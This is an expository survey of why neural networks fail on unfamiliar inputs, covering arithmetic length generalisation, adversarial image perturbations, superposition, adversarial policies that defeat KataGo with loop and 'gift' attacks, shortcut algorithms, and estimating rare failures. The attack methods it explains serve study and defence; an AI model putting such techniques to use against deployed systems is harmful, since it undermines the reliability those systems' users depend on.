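Ten models learned addition from the same examples in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. Their accuracy on 100-digit sums varied widely, and the best scored more than 98%. All ten were perfect on the lengths they had trained on, so a test on those lengths couldn't have identified the best model. Changing the order of the examples or stopping the training at a different point also made a large difference to accuracy on the 100-digit sums.

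Most of the wrong answers were near misses. When the researchers left out two runs with almost no correct answers, more than 90% of the wrong answers had only one wrong digit. These errors were spread fairly evenly over the positions and were about as common with a carry as without one. Larger models weren't consistently better, but longer training examples helped considerably:

| Longest sums in training | Longest sums the model could handle |
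|---|---|
| 10 digits | 10 digits |
| 20 digits | 25 digits |
| 30 digits | 45 digits |
| 40 digits | 100 digits |

Not every failure on longer inputs begins as a small error. Shintani (2026), in *Arithmetic OOD Failure Unfolds in Stages in Minimal GPTs*, trained very small transformers on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. These sums contain every rule that any single column can require. The models nevertheless failed on three-digit sums, and each time Shintani repaired one fault with targeted training examples, another appeared:

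| Fault | Evidence | Effect of the repair |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails when a familiar sum has extra zeros, as in 049 + 007 | Accuracy falls from 92% to 0.08% | Accuracy on these sums rises to 44% |
| The model uses the hundreds digit only to record a carry | The wrong digit's logit is 99 to 288 higher than the right one's | The right digit's logit becomes the higher one, but at most 4.5% of three-digit sums are correct |
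| The model gets the upper digits right but attaches the wrong lower ones | 31% to 42% of sums are correct | 54% to 70% are correct |
| The tens digit is too low without a carry and too high with one | 66% of the hardest sums are correct | 82% are correct |

The second fault is a shortcut that works only on shorter inputs. When a model adds two two-digit numbers, the hundreds digit of the answer can only be 0 or 1, so the model can treat that digit as the carry and always be right. On sums of three-digit numbers, the same rule gave answers that were wrong by enormous margins, so reducing internal noise wouldn't have helped.

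Shintani also explains why the usual test would miss these faults. Suppose a tester sets aside a random fifth of the two-digit sums. A simple table of column rules, compiled from the other four fifths, gives the right answer to every sum in the test. A perfect score therefore doesn't show whether a model can handle a third digit.

### How far the remedies reach

Some designs have made no errors even on the longest inputs their makers could test. In *Exact Learning of Arithmetic with Differentiable Agents*, Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion (2025) trained a small network that works on a grid, much as a person does a sum on squared paper. At each step it reads one square, writes a symbol there, and either moves to a neighbouring square or stays put. It learned from recordings of a correct program that show every intermediate step.

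Wei (2026) used a grid to multiply binary numbers in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*. A network with 321 trainable parameters repeatedly updates every cell from the 3 × 3 block around it and rounds the result to a whole number after each update. This removes any error smaller than one half before the next update, so small errors can't build up.

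| Method | Task | Training inputs | Result on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues' transformer | Decimal addition | Up to 40 digits | Over 98% correct at 100 digits, in the best run |
| Chiang and Cholak's scaled attention | Reading the first symbol | About 10 symbols | No errors at 1,000 symbols |
| Papazov and colleagues' grid network | Decimal addition | Up to 3 digits | No errors found up to 2,450 digits |
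| Papazov and colleagues' grid network | Decimal multiplication | Up to 5 digits | No errors found up to 180 digits |
| Wei's cell network | Binary multiplication | 2 to 6 binary digits | No errors found up to 4,096 binary digits |

Wei's comparison with other designs suggests that rounding isn't enough on its own. A transformer and Mamba, another sequence-processing network, used the same rounding and learned to predict single updates perfectly from the same grids, but they failed when repeating the updates on larger grids. The transformer's attention weighs more cells against one another as the grid grows, while each update in Wei's network depends on nine cells, however long the numbers are.

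For the same reason, someone could check Wei's network completely. If it follows the multiplication rule, no cell ever exceeds 3 and the squares beyond the edge always contain −1, so there are fewer than two million possible 3 × 3 blocks. A network that updates all of them correctly would multiply numbers of any length correctly, given enough memory and reliable hardware. Wei instead tested random multiplications, with 50 pairs at each of the greater lengths.

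The evidence for the grid network of Papazov and colleagues also comes from samples. At each length, they tried ten random pairs of numbers and every pair in which each number repeats a single digit. They stopped increasing the length when the computer ran out of memory. Adding two 2,450-digit numbers takes about 12 million steps. The network writes definite symbols but doesn't round its internal state between steps, so an error could still build up over a longer computation.

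They included repeated digits because of failures in an earlier design, the Neural GPU. Some versions trained on binary numbers of up to 20 digits handled random numbers with 2,000 digits, but all of them failed on certain highly regular inputs with only a few digits.

Both grid methods also had help that a general language model lacks. Wei laid out the partial products in advance, and Papazov and colleagues supplied every step of a correct procedure. Papazov and colleagues say that remedies for ordinary transformers let them handle inputs two or three times as long as those in training, with high but imperfect accuracy.

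*Sketchpad* makes it possible to check a language model's arithmetic on every input by dividing the work into steps with few possible inputs. In long division, for example, its small vision-language model (one that reads images as well as text) estimates the next digit of the result from two digits of the remainder and one of the divisor. This step has only 400 possible inputs. The smallest margin across all 400 was 4.51 with 32-bit numbers and 4.61 with 16-bit numbers on another computer. By the 2e bound, an error that shifts each logit by less than 2.25 can't change the answer to this step, no matter how many digits the division has.

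## Adversarial inputs and errors that add up in one direction

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered or chosen to make a model fail, unlike a long sum, which only gives the model more chances to make a mistake. In the best-known kind, an attacker changes every pixel of an image by an amount too small to notice, and a classifier that recognised the original gets the altered copy wrong. This works because the attacker's changes all push the classifier's score in the same direction, whereas random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and rarely have this effect.

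### How tiny changes add up

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, start from the simplest kind of classifier, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Let s be the correct answer's logit minus a rival's:

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most e (so e now limits the change to an input, not the error in a logit). Changing one input moves s by at most e times the size of its weight. To lower s as far as possible, the attacker reduces every input with a positive weight and raises every input with a negative one. The total shift is then

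e(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

If the signs of the changes are random instead, the shift is zero on average, with a standard deviation of e√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²). When all the weights have the same size w, the aligned shift is ewn and the typical random shift is only ew√n. For w = 0.01 and e = 0.01, this gives:

| Number of inputs | Aligned shift | Typical random shift | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 10 |
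| 10,000 | 1 | 0.01 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 0.1 | 1,000 |

With 10,000 inputs, a random change would have to be 50 times its typical size to reverse an answer with a margin of 0.5. The aligned change reverses it by reducing the margin to −0.5. The answer is safe from every permitted change only if the margin exceeds the aligned shift. Research on certified robustness looks for guarantees of this kind for whole networks.

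The formula is exact for a linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues trained to tell handwritten 3s from 7s. The classifier got 1.6% of ordinary images wrong, but 99% after an aligned change of 0.25 to each pixel, where pixel values range from 0 to 1. People can see a change that large but still read the digits easily.

A deep network has no single weight for each pixel, so the researchers used the local slope, which is how fast the loss rises or falls as a pixel changes. One network for handwritten digits misclassified 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. In one example, changing each pixel by 0.007, about the smallest step an ordinary image file can record, was enough to make GoogLeNet, a photograph classifier, misclassify the image.

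They also checked whether practice with random noise helps:

| Training images | Errors on attacked digits |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% |
| With 0.25 added to or subtracted from each pixel at random | 86.2% |
| With a random amount up to 0.25 added or subtracted | 90.4% |
| Half ordinary, half attacked (larger network) | 17.9% |

Random noise rarely lines up with the weights, so a network can tolerate a lot of it and still be vulnerable to adversarial inputs. Randomly chosen test inputs miss this weakness for the same reason.

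The linear account also helps explain why an image that fools one network often fools another, because networks that learn the same task from similar data should end up with similar slopes. Goodfellow and colleagues altered images to fool a deep network and then gave them to a simple linear classifier. When both models were wrong, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. A much less linear design, which responds only near the examples it has learned, agreed with the deep network in 54.3% of such cases. It still got 55.4% of attacked digits wrong, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on ordinary images. This drop in confidence would have given a warning that the deep network's scores would not.

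Later measurements contradict one part of the account. Many networks compute functions made of flat pieces, and the argument depends on an image and its altered copy lying on roughly the same piece. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that the straight path between them crosses many pieces, more than a path in a random direction does, so the networks are not strictly linear between the two images. The effects of many small changes can still add up if neighbouring pieces have similar slopes, so the finding limits the formula's accuracy for deep networks but does not rule out the basic mechanism.

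### Patterns that predict well but break easily

The formula doesn't explain why training would produce thousands of small weights that correspond to nothing a person can see. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that these weights pick up real patterns in the data. The patterns help classify ordinary images, but an attacker can erase or reverse them with tiny changes to the image.

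Suppose each of 10,000 pixels is 0.005 brighter than average in pictures of cats and 0.005 darker in pictures of dogs, and also varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.1. One pixel is almost useless for telling them apart. But a classifier that gives every pixel a weight of 0.01 scores cats at 0.5 on average and dogs at −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.1. It would get about one picture in 3.5 million wrong. An attacker who darkens every pixel by 0.01 moves a typical cat's score from 0.5 to −0.5.

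This classifier adds up the pixels exactly, so it makes no internal error that more precise arithmetic could fix. It relies on a faint darkness that marks dogs in the data, rather than on the features people use, and the attacker has added that darkness to the picture of a cat.

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an image x into a number. With y = 1 for one class and y = −1 for the other, a feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is positive, and robust if that average stays positive when an attacker makes the worst permitted change to each image. In the example, the average is 0.5 before the attack and −0.5 afterwards, so the brightness pattern is useful but not robust.

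To test whether real images contain such patterns, the researchers altered each training image slightly so that an ordinary classifier assigned it to another class, and then gave it that class as its label. A slightly altered photograph of a dog might now have the label "cat". To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled. They trained a new network on it and tested that network on ordinary images with correct labels:

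| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, new class chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, new class fixed by the old one | 43.7% | 64.4% |

CIFAR-10 consists of small photographs in ten categories, so guessing would give 10% accuracy. The last row is the strongest evidence. If every dog photograph is labeled "cat" in training, a network that learns from the visible dog will call dogs cats in the test. To reach 43.7%, the network must have learned mostly from the tiny alterations, and what it learned must also apply to unaltered images.

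The researchers also built images that contained mainly the features used by a network already trained to resist attacks. Ordinary training on those images, with no attacked examples, produced a fairly robust network. Since the training method stayed the same, the data is an important part of the cause.

In another test, they trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a single classifier. The designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for that classifier. This is consistent with the idea that networks share weaknesses when they pick up the same fragile patterns.

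It is less clear what these patterns look like. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) proposes that many of them are small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than accidents of the dataset. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) disputes that adversarial patterns are useful in the way ordinary image features are. It argues that if they were, a network should be able to learn good general representations from them alone, which is a harder test than classifying the same ten categories.

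Fragile features can't explain every attack. Ilyas and colleagues point out that Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples from which a new network learns nothing useful. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such cases adversarial bugs and describes them as blind spots of one set of weights. These bugs are closer to internal errors because the alteration adds nothing that predicts the wrong class in the data.

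### Interference between overlapping features

Superposition offers another explanation, which does involve an approximation. A layer with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to one another. If a network stores more features than that, some directions must overlap, and reading one feature also picks up part of the others:

reading of feature j = aⱼ + Σ aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over the other features i

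Here aᵢ is the activation of feature i, vᵢ is its direction (a vector of length 1), and the sum is the interference. Suppose that 100 features each overlap with feature j by 0.1. An ordinary image that activates only three of them, even fully, adds at most 0.3 to the reading. An attacker who activates all 100 by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1, as much as if feature j were fully active. The linear account describes the same kind of sum, but this one occurs inside the network.

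This can change the answer of a network that has four classes, A, B, C and D, but only two dimensions. Suppose the network has to name the class with the most evidence, and it stores A and C as opposites in one dimension and B and D as opposites in the other. A's score is then the evidence for A minus the evidence for C, and B's score is the evidence for B minus the evidence for D.

| | A | B | C | D |
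|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original evidence | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Original score | 0.9 | 0.6 | −0.9 | −0.6 |
| Altered evidence | 0.79 | 0.71 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Altered score | 0.68 | 0.71 | −0.68 | −0.71 |

A still has the most evidence after the change, but the network now answers B. The margin fell from 0.3 to −0.03. With four dimensions, the scores would equal the evidence and the margin would still be positive, at 0.08. The compressed version is a good approximation as long as opposite classes rarely have evidence at the same time.

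In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2026), Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues trained networks on a task of this kind. The networks answered more than 95% of ordinary inputs correctly. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if it changed the network's answer but not the correct one. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded at any perturbation size they tried. With a fixed number of dimensions, adding classes made the network steadily easier to attack.

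They also calculated the most effective attack from the network's weights and compared it with the attacks that a standard search found. The two had a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97, where 1 means the same direction and random directions scored 0. This is weaker evidence that overlapping features caused the attacks than it looks, because the formula for the best attack holds in any linear network, with or without overlap. It is much better evidence that the attacks disappeared in the uncompressed network.

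In the same task, overlap also determined whether an attack on one network worked on another. Networks with different random starting weights arranged their features differently when the inputs were independent, and only 5% of attacks carried over. When evidence for certain classes tended to appear together, the networks arranged their features in almost the same way, and 98% of attacks carried over.

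The evidence from image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues placed a narrow layer before the final matrix of a vision transformer, a transformer that processes images as a grid of patches. An attack that turns a truck into a car also moves the scores of unrelated classes, for instance lowering horse and raising ship. The researchers predicted these side effects from the overlaps in the final matrix and compared them with the way the altered pixels pushed each class:

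| Dimensions for the ten CIFAR-10 classes | Correlation with the prediction | Accuracy on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.89 | 58.7% |
| 3 | 0.81 | 79.0% |
| 5 | 0.59 | 87.4% |
| 10 | 0.16 | 89.3% |

With 100 classes, the correlation fell from 0.61 at 20 dimensions to 0.34 at 100. These figures relate to which other scores an attack disturbs, not how small a successful attack can be, so they don't establish that overlap made the classifiers vulnerable. The prediction also works best in the networks with the lowest classification accuracy.

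But a network can compress its features without a narrow layer. In a version with 384 dimensions, when the penalty on large weights was stronger, 95% of the variation fit in 6 dimensions instead of 29, and the correlation rose from 0.14 to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient for adversarial examples but not necessary.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, suggest that superposition may be the main cause of adversarial examples. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and reconstruct them. When they made the features rarer in the data, the networks stored more of them, which generally made the networks easier to attack. Vulnerability dipped, however, when the networks stored features in opposite pairs, so the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of overlap.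 Networks trained on attacked inputs stored fewer features, with about half the average overlap of ordinary networks.

Gorton and Lewis then examined ResNet18, a standard image classifier. They could not change its superposition directly, so they compared versions with different amounts of training against attacks. For each version they trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rebuilds activations from a small number of features. The autoencoders rebuilt activations more accurately for the more robust versions, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But this result also fits the account of Ilyas and colleagues. Training against attacks discourages fragile features, which could leave fewer features to store, whether or not overlap caused the vulnerability.

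They also counted active features in the last stage of ResNet18. Ordinary images activated 126 on average, and images from a strong attack that adjusts the pixels in many steps activated 351, which is consistent with interference. But images from a weaker, one-step attack activated only 128, so not all attacks cause a large increase.

Both explanations can be true of the same network. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network can learn from relabelled images because the alterations contain combinations of useful features that interfere with one another. Stevinson and colleagues add that the same feature could be robust or fragile depending on whether its direction overlaps with the directions that determine the answer. To measure how much each contributes, researchers would need to vary the overlap throughout an ordinary classifier without changing its data.

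Research from late 2026 casts doubt on how much single neurons mix unrelated concepts. In October, Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of the neurons in one open language model have one main function, if positive and negative activations are treated separately. In November, Anthropic researchers reported in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability* that a neuron rarely contributes two unrelated concepts at once. These findings weaken any version of the superposition account in which attackers exploit the unrelated meanings of individual neurons.

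Directions can overlap even if every neuron has a single job, and Stevinson and colleagues measured this overlap. Llama 3 8B, for example, scores more than 128,000 tokens but has only 4,096 dimensions in its residual stream, so the directions for those tokens can't all be at right angles. Also, the experiments on attacks used image classifiers and small artificial networks, so an estimate from one language model is weak evidence about those systems.

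### Legal moves that defeat superhuman Go programs

In the board game Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid. Every position results from legal moves, so an attacker can't adjust the input freely, as they could adjust the pixels of an image. Connected stones of one colour form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and the opponent captures the group by filling the last of them.

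KataGo is a Go program much stronger than any human player. Its neural network, trained through self-play, suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and a search then explores possible continuations. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed copy of KataGo. They could see the network's output for any position, but not its weights.

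The first opponent trained against KataGo won by getting it to pass too early, which ended the game while KataGo was behind on points. A simple rule against early passing stopped this completely. The next opponent found a deeper weakness. It lets KataGo form a large loop of stones around one of its own groups, then gradually surrounds and captures the loop. KataGo usually fails to detect the danger until it is too late.

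| KataGo's search steps per move | Games | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 steps. At 10 million steps, a move can take more than an hour on good home hardware. The attacker loses to amateurs, so it beats KataGo by exploiting a specific fault, not by playing better Go. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online.

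Other programs have the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. People have since used the attacker's method to beat both programs.

### What goes wrong inside the Go networks

KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of a game that it loses in this way. That estimate often drops only one move before the capture. KataGo's error is large, unlike in a borderline carry, where a small internal error tips a close decision.

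Wang and colleagues looked for the source by comparing two positions that differed by a single stone, which broke the loop in one of them. The network's activations were fairly similar up to layer 25. At layer 26, they differed strongly in a few channels, each of which holds one number for every point on the board. Training on loop positions changed the same channels in a similar way. These results show where the network's response to loops changes, but not what it computes there. The researchers compared activations without patching them, so the evidence is correlational.

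KataGo's developer, David Wu, has proposed a specific fault. KataGo's network is convolutional, so each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points. It could count a large group's liberties by passing a running count from stone to stone. This works if the stones form a line or branch like a tree, because each liberty then reaches a given stone by only one route.

In a loop of stones, a liberty count can reach the same stone by two routes. Suppose a ring has only two liberties, both beside the same stone. A count of two reaches a stone on the far side from the left and another two from the right, which makes four. If the counts keep circulating, the total grows further. The network would then treat a group in danger as safe. If an opposing stone replaced one of the other stones in the ring, only one route would remain, and the count would correctly be two.

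Wu offers this as a likely but unconfirmed explanation. It fits his observation that the misjudgement disappears when he edits a position to break the loop while keeping the inner group surrounded. It would also explain why training didn't correct the fault. Wu estimates that large loops in real danger occur in fewer than one ordinary game in a thousand, so a method that miscounts only those would almost always give the right answer.

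Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether the convolutional design caused the weakness. They trained a Go program with a vision transformer, which can compare distant points directly. It reached the level of top human players, but a retrained version of the attacker still won 78% of games against it at 65,536 search steps. Convolution therefore can't be the whole cause. The transformer could have learned a similar faulty count, since it also trained by playing against itself and large loops would seldom have come up in those games.

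Tseng and colleagues conclude that the programs fail to represent loops as a feature. This case differs from the faint brightness pattern that separates cats from dogs, because the rules of Go determine exactly whether the opponent can capture a group. KataGo's estimate of the outcome is wrong, and no alternative pattern makes it right. Even if Wu's account of the miscount is mistaken, KataGo's algorithm is therefore approximate in the sense that its rules for judging groups hold only for some positions.

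### Defences that repair one loop at a time

In December 2022, KataGo's training began to include games that started from positions with dangerous loops. These made up 0.08% of the games at first and later a few tenths of a percent. The new networks defended well against the original attacker. Tseng and colleagues then trained new attackers against them, and also tried a more thorough defence, alternately retraining KataGo and its attacker for nine rounds.

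| Defence | Attack | Search steps per move | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop positions in training, December 2023 network | Retrained loop attack | 4,096 | 65% |
| Loop positions in training, December 2023 network | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Additional positions, May 2024 network | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
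| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained loop attack | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of retraining | Separately trained loop attack | 4,096 | 4% |

The defences had some effect. According to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, the retrained loop attack won 65% of games against the December 2023 network when KataGo used 4,096 search steps, and 27% when it used 65,536. The separately trained attack on the nine-round version almost stopped working with more search. But no defence held against every new attacker, and training an attacker took far less computing power than training the network it beat. The attacker from the last of the nine rounds needed 26% as much, and the separately trained one needed less than 5%.

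In the gift attack, which doesn't use a loop, the attacker sets up a position where KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating earlier positions. KataGo's network receives an input that marks the moves this rule forbids, so missing information doesn't explain the mistake. Nobody has traced the mistake's internal cause, and it could be a separate fault.

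The loops in the successful attacks differed in size, position and the shape of the group inside. People find these differences minor and can defend against all the attacks in much the same way. The retrained networks learned to handle the versions they had trained on, but not the next variation. One would expect this if the extra training had added exceptions for particular loops and left the general method for judging groups unchanged.

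## What a test of outputs can and cannot establish

The retrained Go networks did well against the attacker they had trained against, but those results were a poor guide to how they evaluated groups of stones in general. Small language models that track a shuffled row of objects are easier to study, because researchers have found two different algorithms that achieve the same perfect score.

### Two algorithms behind one score

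Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, trained language models on sequences of rearrangements of three or five objects. After each rearrangement, the model had to output the current order. For example, take the row ABC and these four rearrangements:

1. Swap the first two objects, which gives BAC.
2. Swap the last two, which gives BCA.
3. Swap the first two, which gives CBA.
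4. Move the first object to the end, which gives BAC.

The researchers found no sign that the models work through the steps in order, as people naturally would. Some models use a composition algorithm, which combines neighbouring rearrangements in pairs. Steps 1 and 2 together move the first object to the end, and steps 3 and 4 together swap the last two. Combining these two results gives BAC. Each round doubles the number of steps each result covers, so seven rounds are enough for 100 steps.

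Other models first work out parity, which is whether a rearrangement takes an odd or an even number of swaps. Steps 1 to 3 are one swap each and step 4 takes two, so the total is five, which is odd. Only three of the six possible orders, BAC, ACB and CBA, are an odd number of swaps away from ABC. The model then chooses among these three with a further computation, which also combines rearrangements in pairs. The parity rule is always correct. How the models make the final choice is less clear, and Li and colleagues suspect that this part is brittle and may rely on memorisation.

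Li and colleagues told the two kinds of model apart by looking inside them. In parity-first models, a linear probe could read the parity in early layers, and a few attention heads attended mainly to the odd rearrangements. In composition models, a probe could read the parity only in the last layer or not at all, and no attention heads did this. Activation patching sorted the models into the same two groups. The researchers caution that a model using either algorithm must show the corresponding signs, but the signs don't prove that it uses exactly that algorithm.

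Composition models and parity-first models were both perfect on sequences of up to about 100 steps, the length they were trained on, and then became much less accurate. The composition models generally stayed accurate on longer sequences. Parity-first models still got the parity right at lengths where they had begun to get the order wrong, so their weakness is in choosing among the orders with that parity.

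In a further experiment, five GPT-2 models learned from sequences that grew from 10 steps to 25, then 50, then 100. After the 25-step stage, all five were perfect at that length. The two that used the composition algorithm could extend what they had learned at 25 steps to 50 steps, but the three that used the parity-first algorithm could not. Five models are a small sample, but all of them would have scored the same on tests of up to 25 steps, however many sequences the tester tried.

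Even the order of the training examples could determine whether a model learned the composition algorithm or the parity-first one. GPT-2 models split about evenly between the two. Pythia models tended to learn the composition algorithm if they had first been trained on ordinary text, and the parity-first one if they had not. Li and colleagues could also steer models toward either algorithm by training them on a different task first. Models that first learned to predict only the parity went on to use the parity-first algorithm, while previously untrained models always learned the composition algorithm if they were first trained on artificial documents with recurring topics.

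### Training data that favour a shortcut

Tracking a row of objects is an example of running an automaton, a simple machine that reads one symbol at a time and moves between a fixed set of states. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) uses "shortcut" for any method that finds the final state in far fewer successive steps than there are symbols. Combining rearrangements in pairs is a shortcut in this sense, although it is exact at any length for which the network has enough layers. The shortcuts that networks learned were brittle on unfamiliar inputs, so a network that scores well may have learned something less general than the exact method.

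*From Shortcut to Induction Head* (Kawata, Song and colleagues, 2025) works out which training data lead to a shortcut in the more usual sense, a rule that works only on the training distribution. In the paper's task, a special trigger token appears twice in a sequence, and the model must repeat the token that followed the trigger's first appearance. A general solution is to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it. Researchers call an attention head that does this an induction head.

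The training sequences also allow an easier solution. Each sequence has as many filler tokens before the first trigger as between the answer and the second trigger. With four in each place, the answer is at position 6 and the second trigger is at position 11. If the second trigger is at position p, the answer is always at (p + 1)/2, so a model can copy from there without looking for the first trigger. This rule fails on a test sequence with two filler tokens before the first trigger and four after the answer. The answer is then at position 4 and the second trigger at position 9, so a model using this rule copies the filler token at position 5.

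Kawata and colleagues measure the variety of the training data with a ratio. If q(ℓ) is the share of sequences with ℓ filler tokens in each gap, then

R = max[q(ℓ)/ℓ] / Σ[q(ℓ)/ℓ].

A low ratio means that no single length dominates:

| Lengths of the gaps in training | R |
|---|---|
| Always the same | 1 |
| 1 to 10, equally common | 0.34 |
| 11 to 20, equally common | 0.14 |

With unlimited data, a model trained on a low enough ratio provably copies correctly for every combination of gaps, while one trained on a high enough ratio provably fails on some. Both thresholds shrink in proportion to the number of different trigger tokens. The proof covers a one-layer transformer that receives each token's predecessor as part of its input and is trained with one large step on each of its two weight matrices. It doesn't give a threshold for ordinary language models, but it explains how either solution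 can produce a perfect training score. A test set drawn from the same sequences has the same equal gaps, so it can't distinguish the two solutions either.

### No failures in 3,000 tests

Suppose a model answers 3,000 random test items without a mistake. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent items all coming out right is (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.1% and n = 3,000, this chance is about 5%. A model that failed more often than that would get a perfect score less than 5% of the time, so the tester can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than 0.1%. The limit is roughly 3/n for any large number of tests:

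| Tests without a failure | Highest plausible failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 300,000 | 0.001% | 10 |

The true failure rate may be far below the limit. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that when a failure is much rarer than 1 in n, a sample of n outputs will almost always contain no failures, so the test can't distinguish a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

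The calculation assumes that the test items are independent, that the marking is reliable, and that the items come from the same distribution as the inputs in use. A set of 3,000 items generated from 30 templates may amount to far fewer independent tests. The model may also have memorised items that were in its training data. Barez and colleagues report that even a single copy of a benchmark in the training data can inflate the result.

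The assumption about the distribution matters most for rare inputs. Suppose a model adds numbers from 0 to 999,999 correctly, except whenever a carry from the units has to pass through all five of the other columns, as in 555,555 + 444,445 = 1,000,000. This requires the units to add up to at least 10 (45 of the 100 pairs of digits) and every other column to add up to exactly 9 (10 of the 100 pairs). The chance is 0.45 × 0.1⁵, or 4.5 in a million, so the model would still pass a test of 3,000 random sums about 98.7% of the time.

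The tester's limit of 0.1% would be correct for random sums. But someone might use the model to check whether two amounts add up to 1,000,000. If the first amount is a random whole number, nine out of ten correct pairs need this carry. The failure rate would rise from 4.5 in a million on random sums to 90% on these pairs, with no change in the model.

A tester who suspects certain kinds of input are difficult can test each kind separately. Dividing 3,000 items among ten kinds gives 300 of each, and no failures in 300 items limits the failure rate for that kind to about 1% with 95% confidence. For all ten limits to hold together at that confidence, each has to be about 1.8%. These limits are much looser than the 0.1% limit from pooling all 3,000 items, but they hold even if some kinds become far more common in use.

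### Estimating failures too rare to sample

Importance sampling makes a rare failure common in the test, then corrects the estimate to account for this. If inputs have probability p(x) in use and q(x) in the test, each observed failure counts as p(x)/q(x) failures. In the example above, a tester could make half of 3,000 sums require the long carry. These sums would then be 0.5/0.0000045, or about 111,000, times as common in the test as in use. If all 1,500 came out wrong, the estimated failure rate would be (1,500/111,000)/3,000, or 4.5 in a million, which matches the true rate.

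This works only if the tester can find inputs that cause the failure. Wu and Hilton tried two automatic search methods, both of which use the model's gradients. They also tried two ways to estimate the probability of failure without finding any failures. The first fits a bell curve to the difference between the target token's logit and the highest logit, then calculates how often the difference would reach zero. The second splits each final activation into two parts and combines every first part with every second part. This turns n samples into n² artificial activations, but it assumes the two parts are independent.

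They tested these methods on transformers with one, two and four layers. The task was to estimate how often a given token would get the highest logit on random text of a specified kind. The true probabilities, estimated from more than four billion random samples, lay between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so ordinary sampling would on average have produced even the most common of these tokens less than once.

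Both importance-sampling methods were more accurate than recombining activations, and the bell curve was barely better than giving the same estimate for every token. But Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in a real application. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) repeated the comparison with a score that needs no such adjustment. For the rarest tokens, importance sampling often found no examples and returned an estimate of zero. Recombining activations overestimated the probabilities, particularly for these tokens.

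Their own method estimates the probability of failure in stages. It first estimates how often the target token's logit comes within some distance of the highest one, then how often it comes closer still, given that it has already come that close. Nine stages with a probability of one in ten each would give an overall probability of one in a billion. The estimates were less biased than those from recombined activations, but varied more from token to token. Which method ranked first depended on how errors were weighted. Recombining activations did better when underestimates counted much more heavily than overestimates, because its errors were mostly overestimates.

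A search for failing inputs can also be hopeless even when the probability of failure is easy to calculate. Wu and Hilton's example is a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Treating the output as random still gives the right probability. This is an argument for methods that use the model's activations, although they go beyond output-only evaluation. So far, the results cover only very small models and single tokens, on texts whose tokens are drawn independently.

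Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so one query can produce a harmful answer on some attempts and not on others. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the probability that a query produces the unwanted behaviour, even if no harmful answer appeared in the test. They forecast how high this probability will be for the riskiest query in a much larger set. The forecast assumes that the negative logarithm of this probability falls as a power of the number of queries. For example, if it halves with every tenfold increase:

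| Number of queries | Negative logarithm | Probability for the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 16 | 0.00001% |
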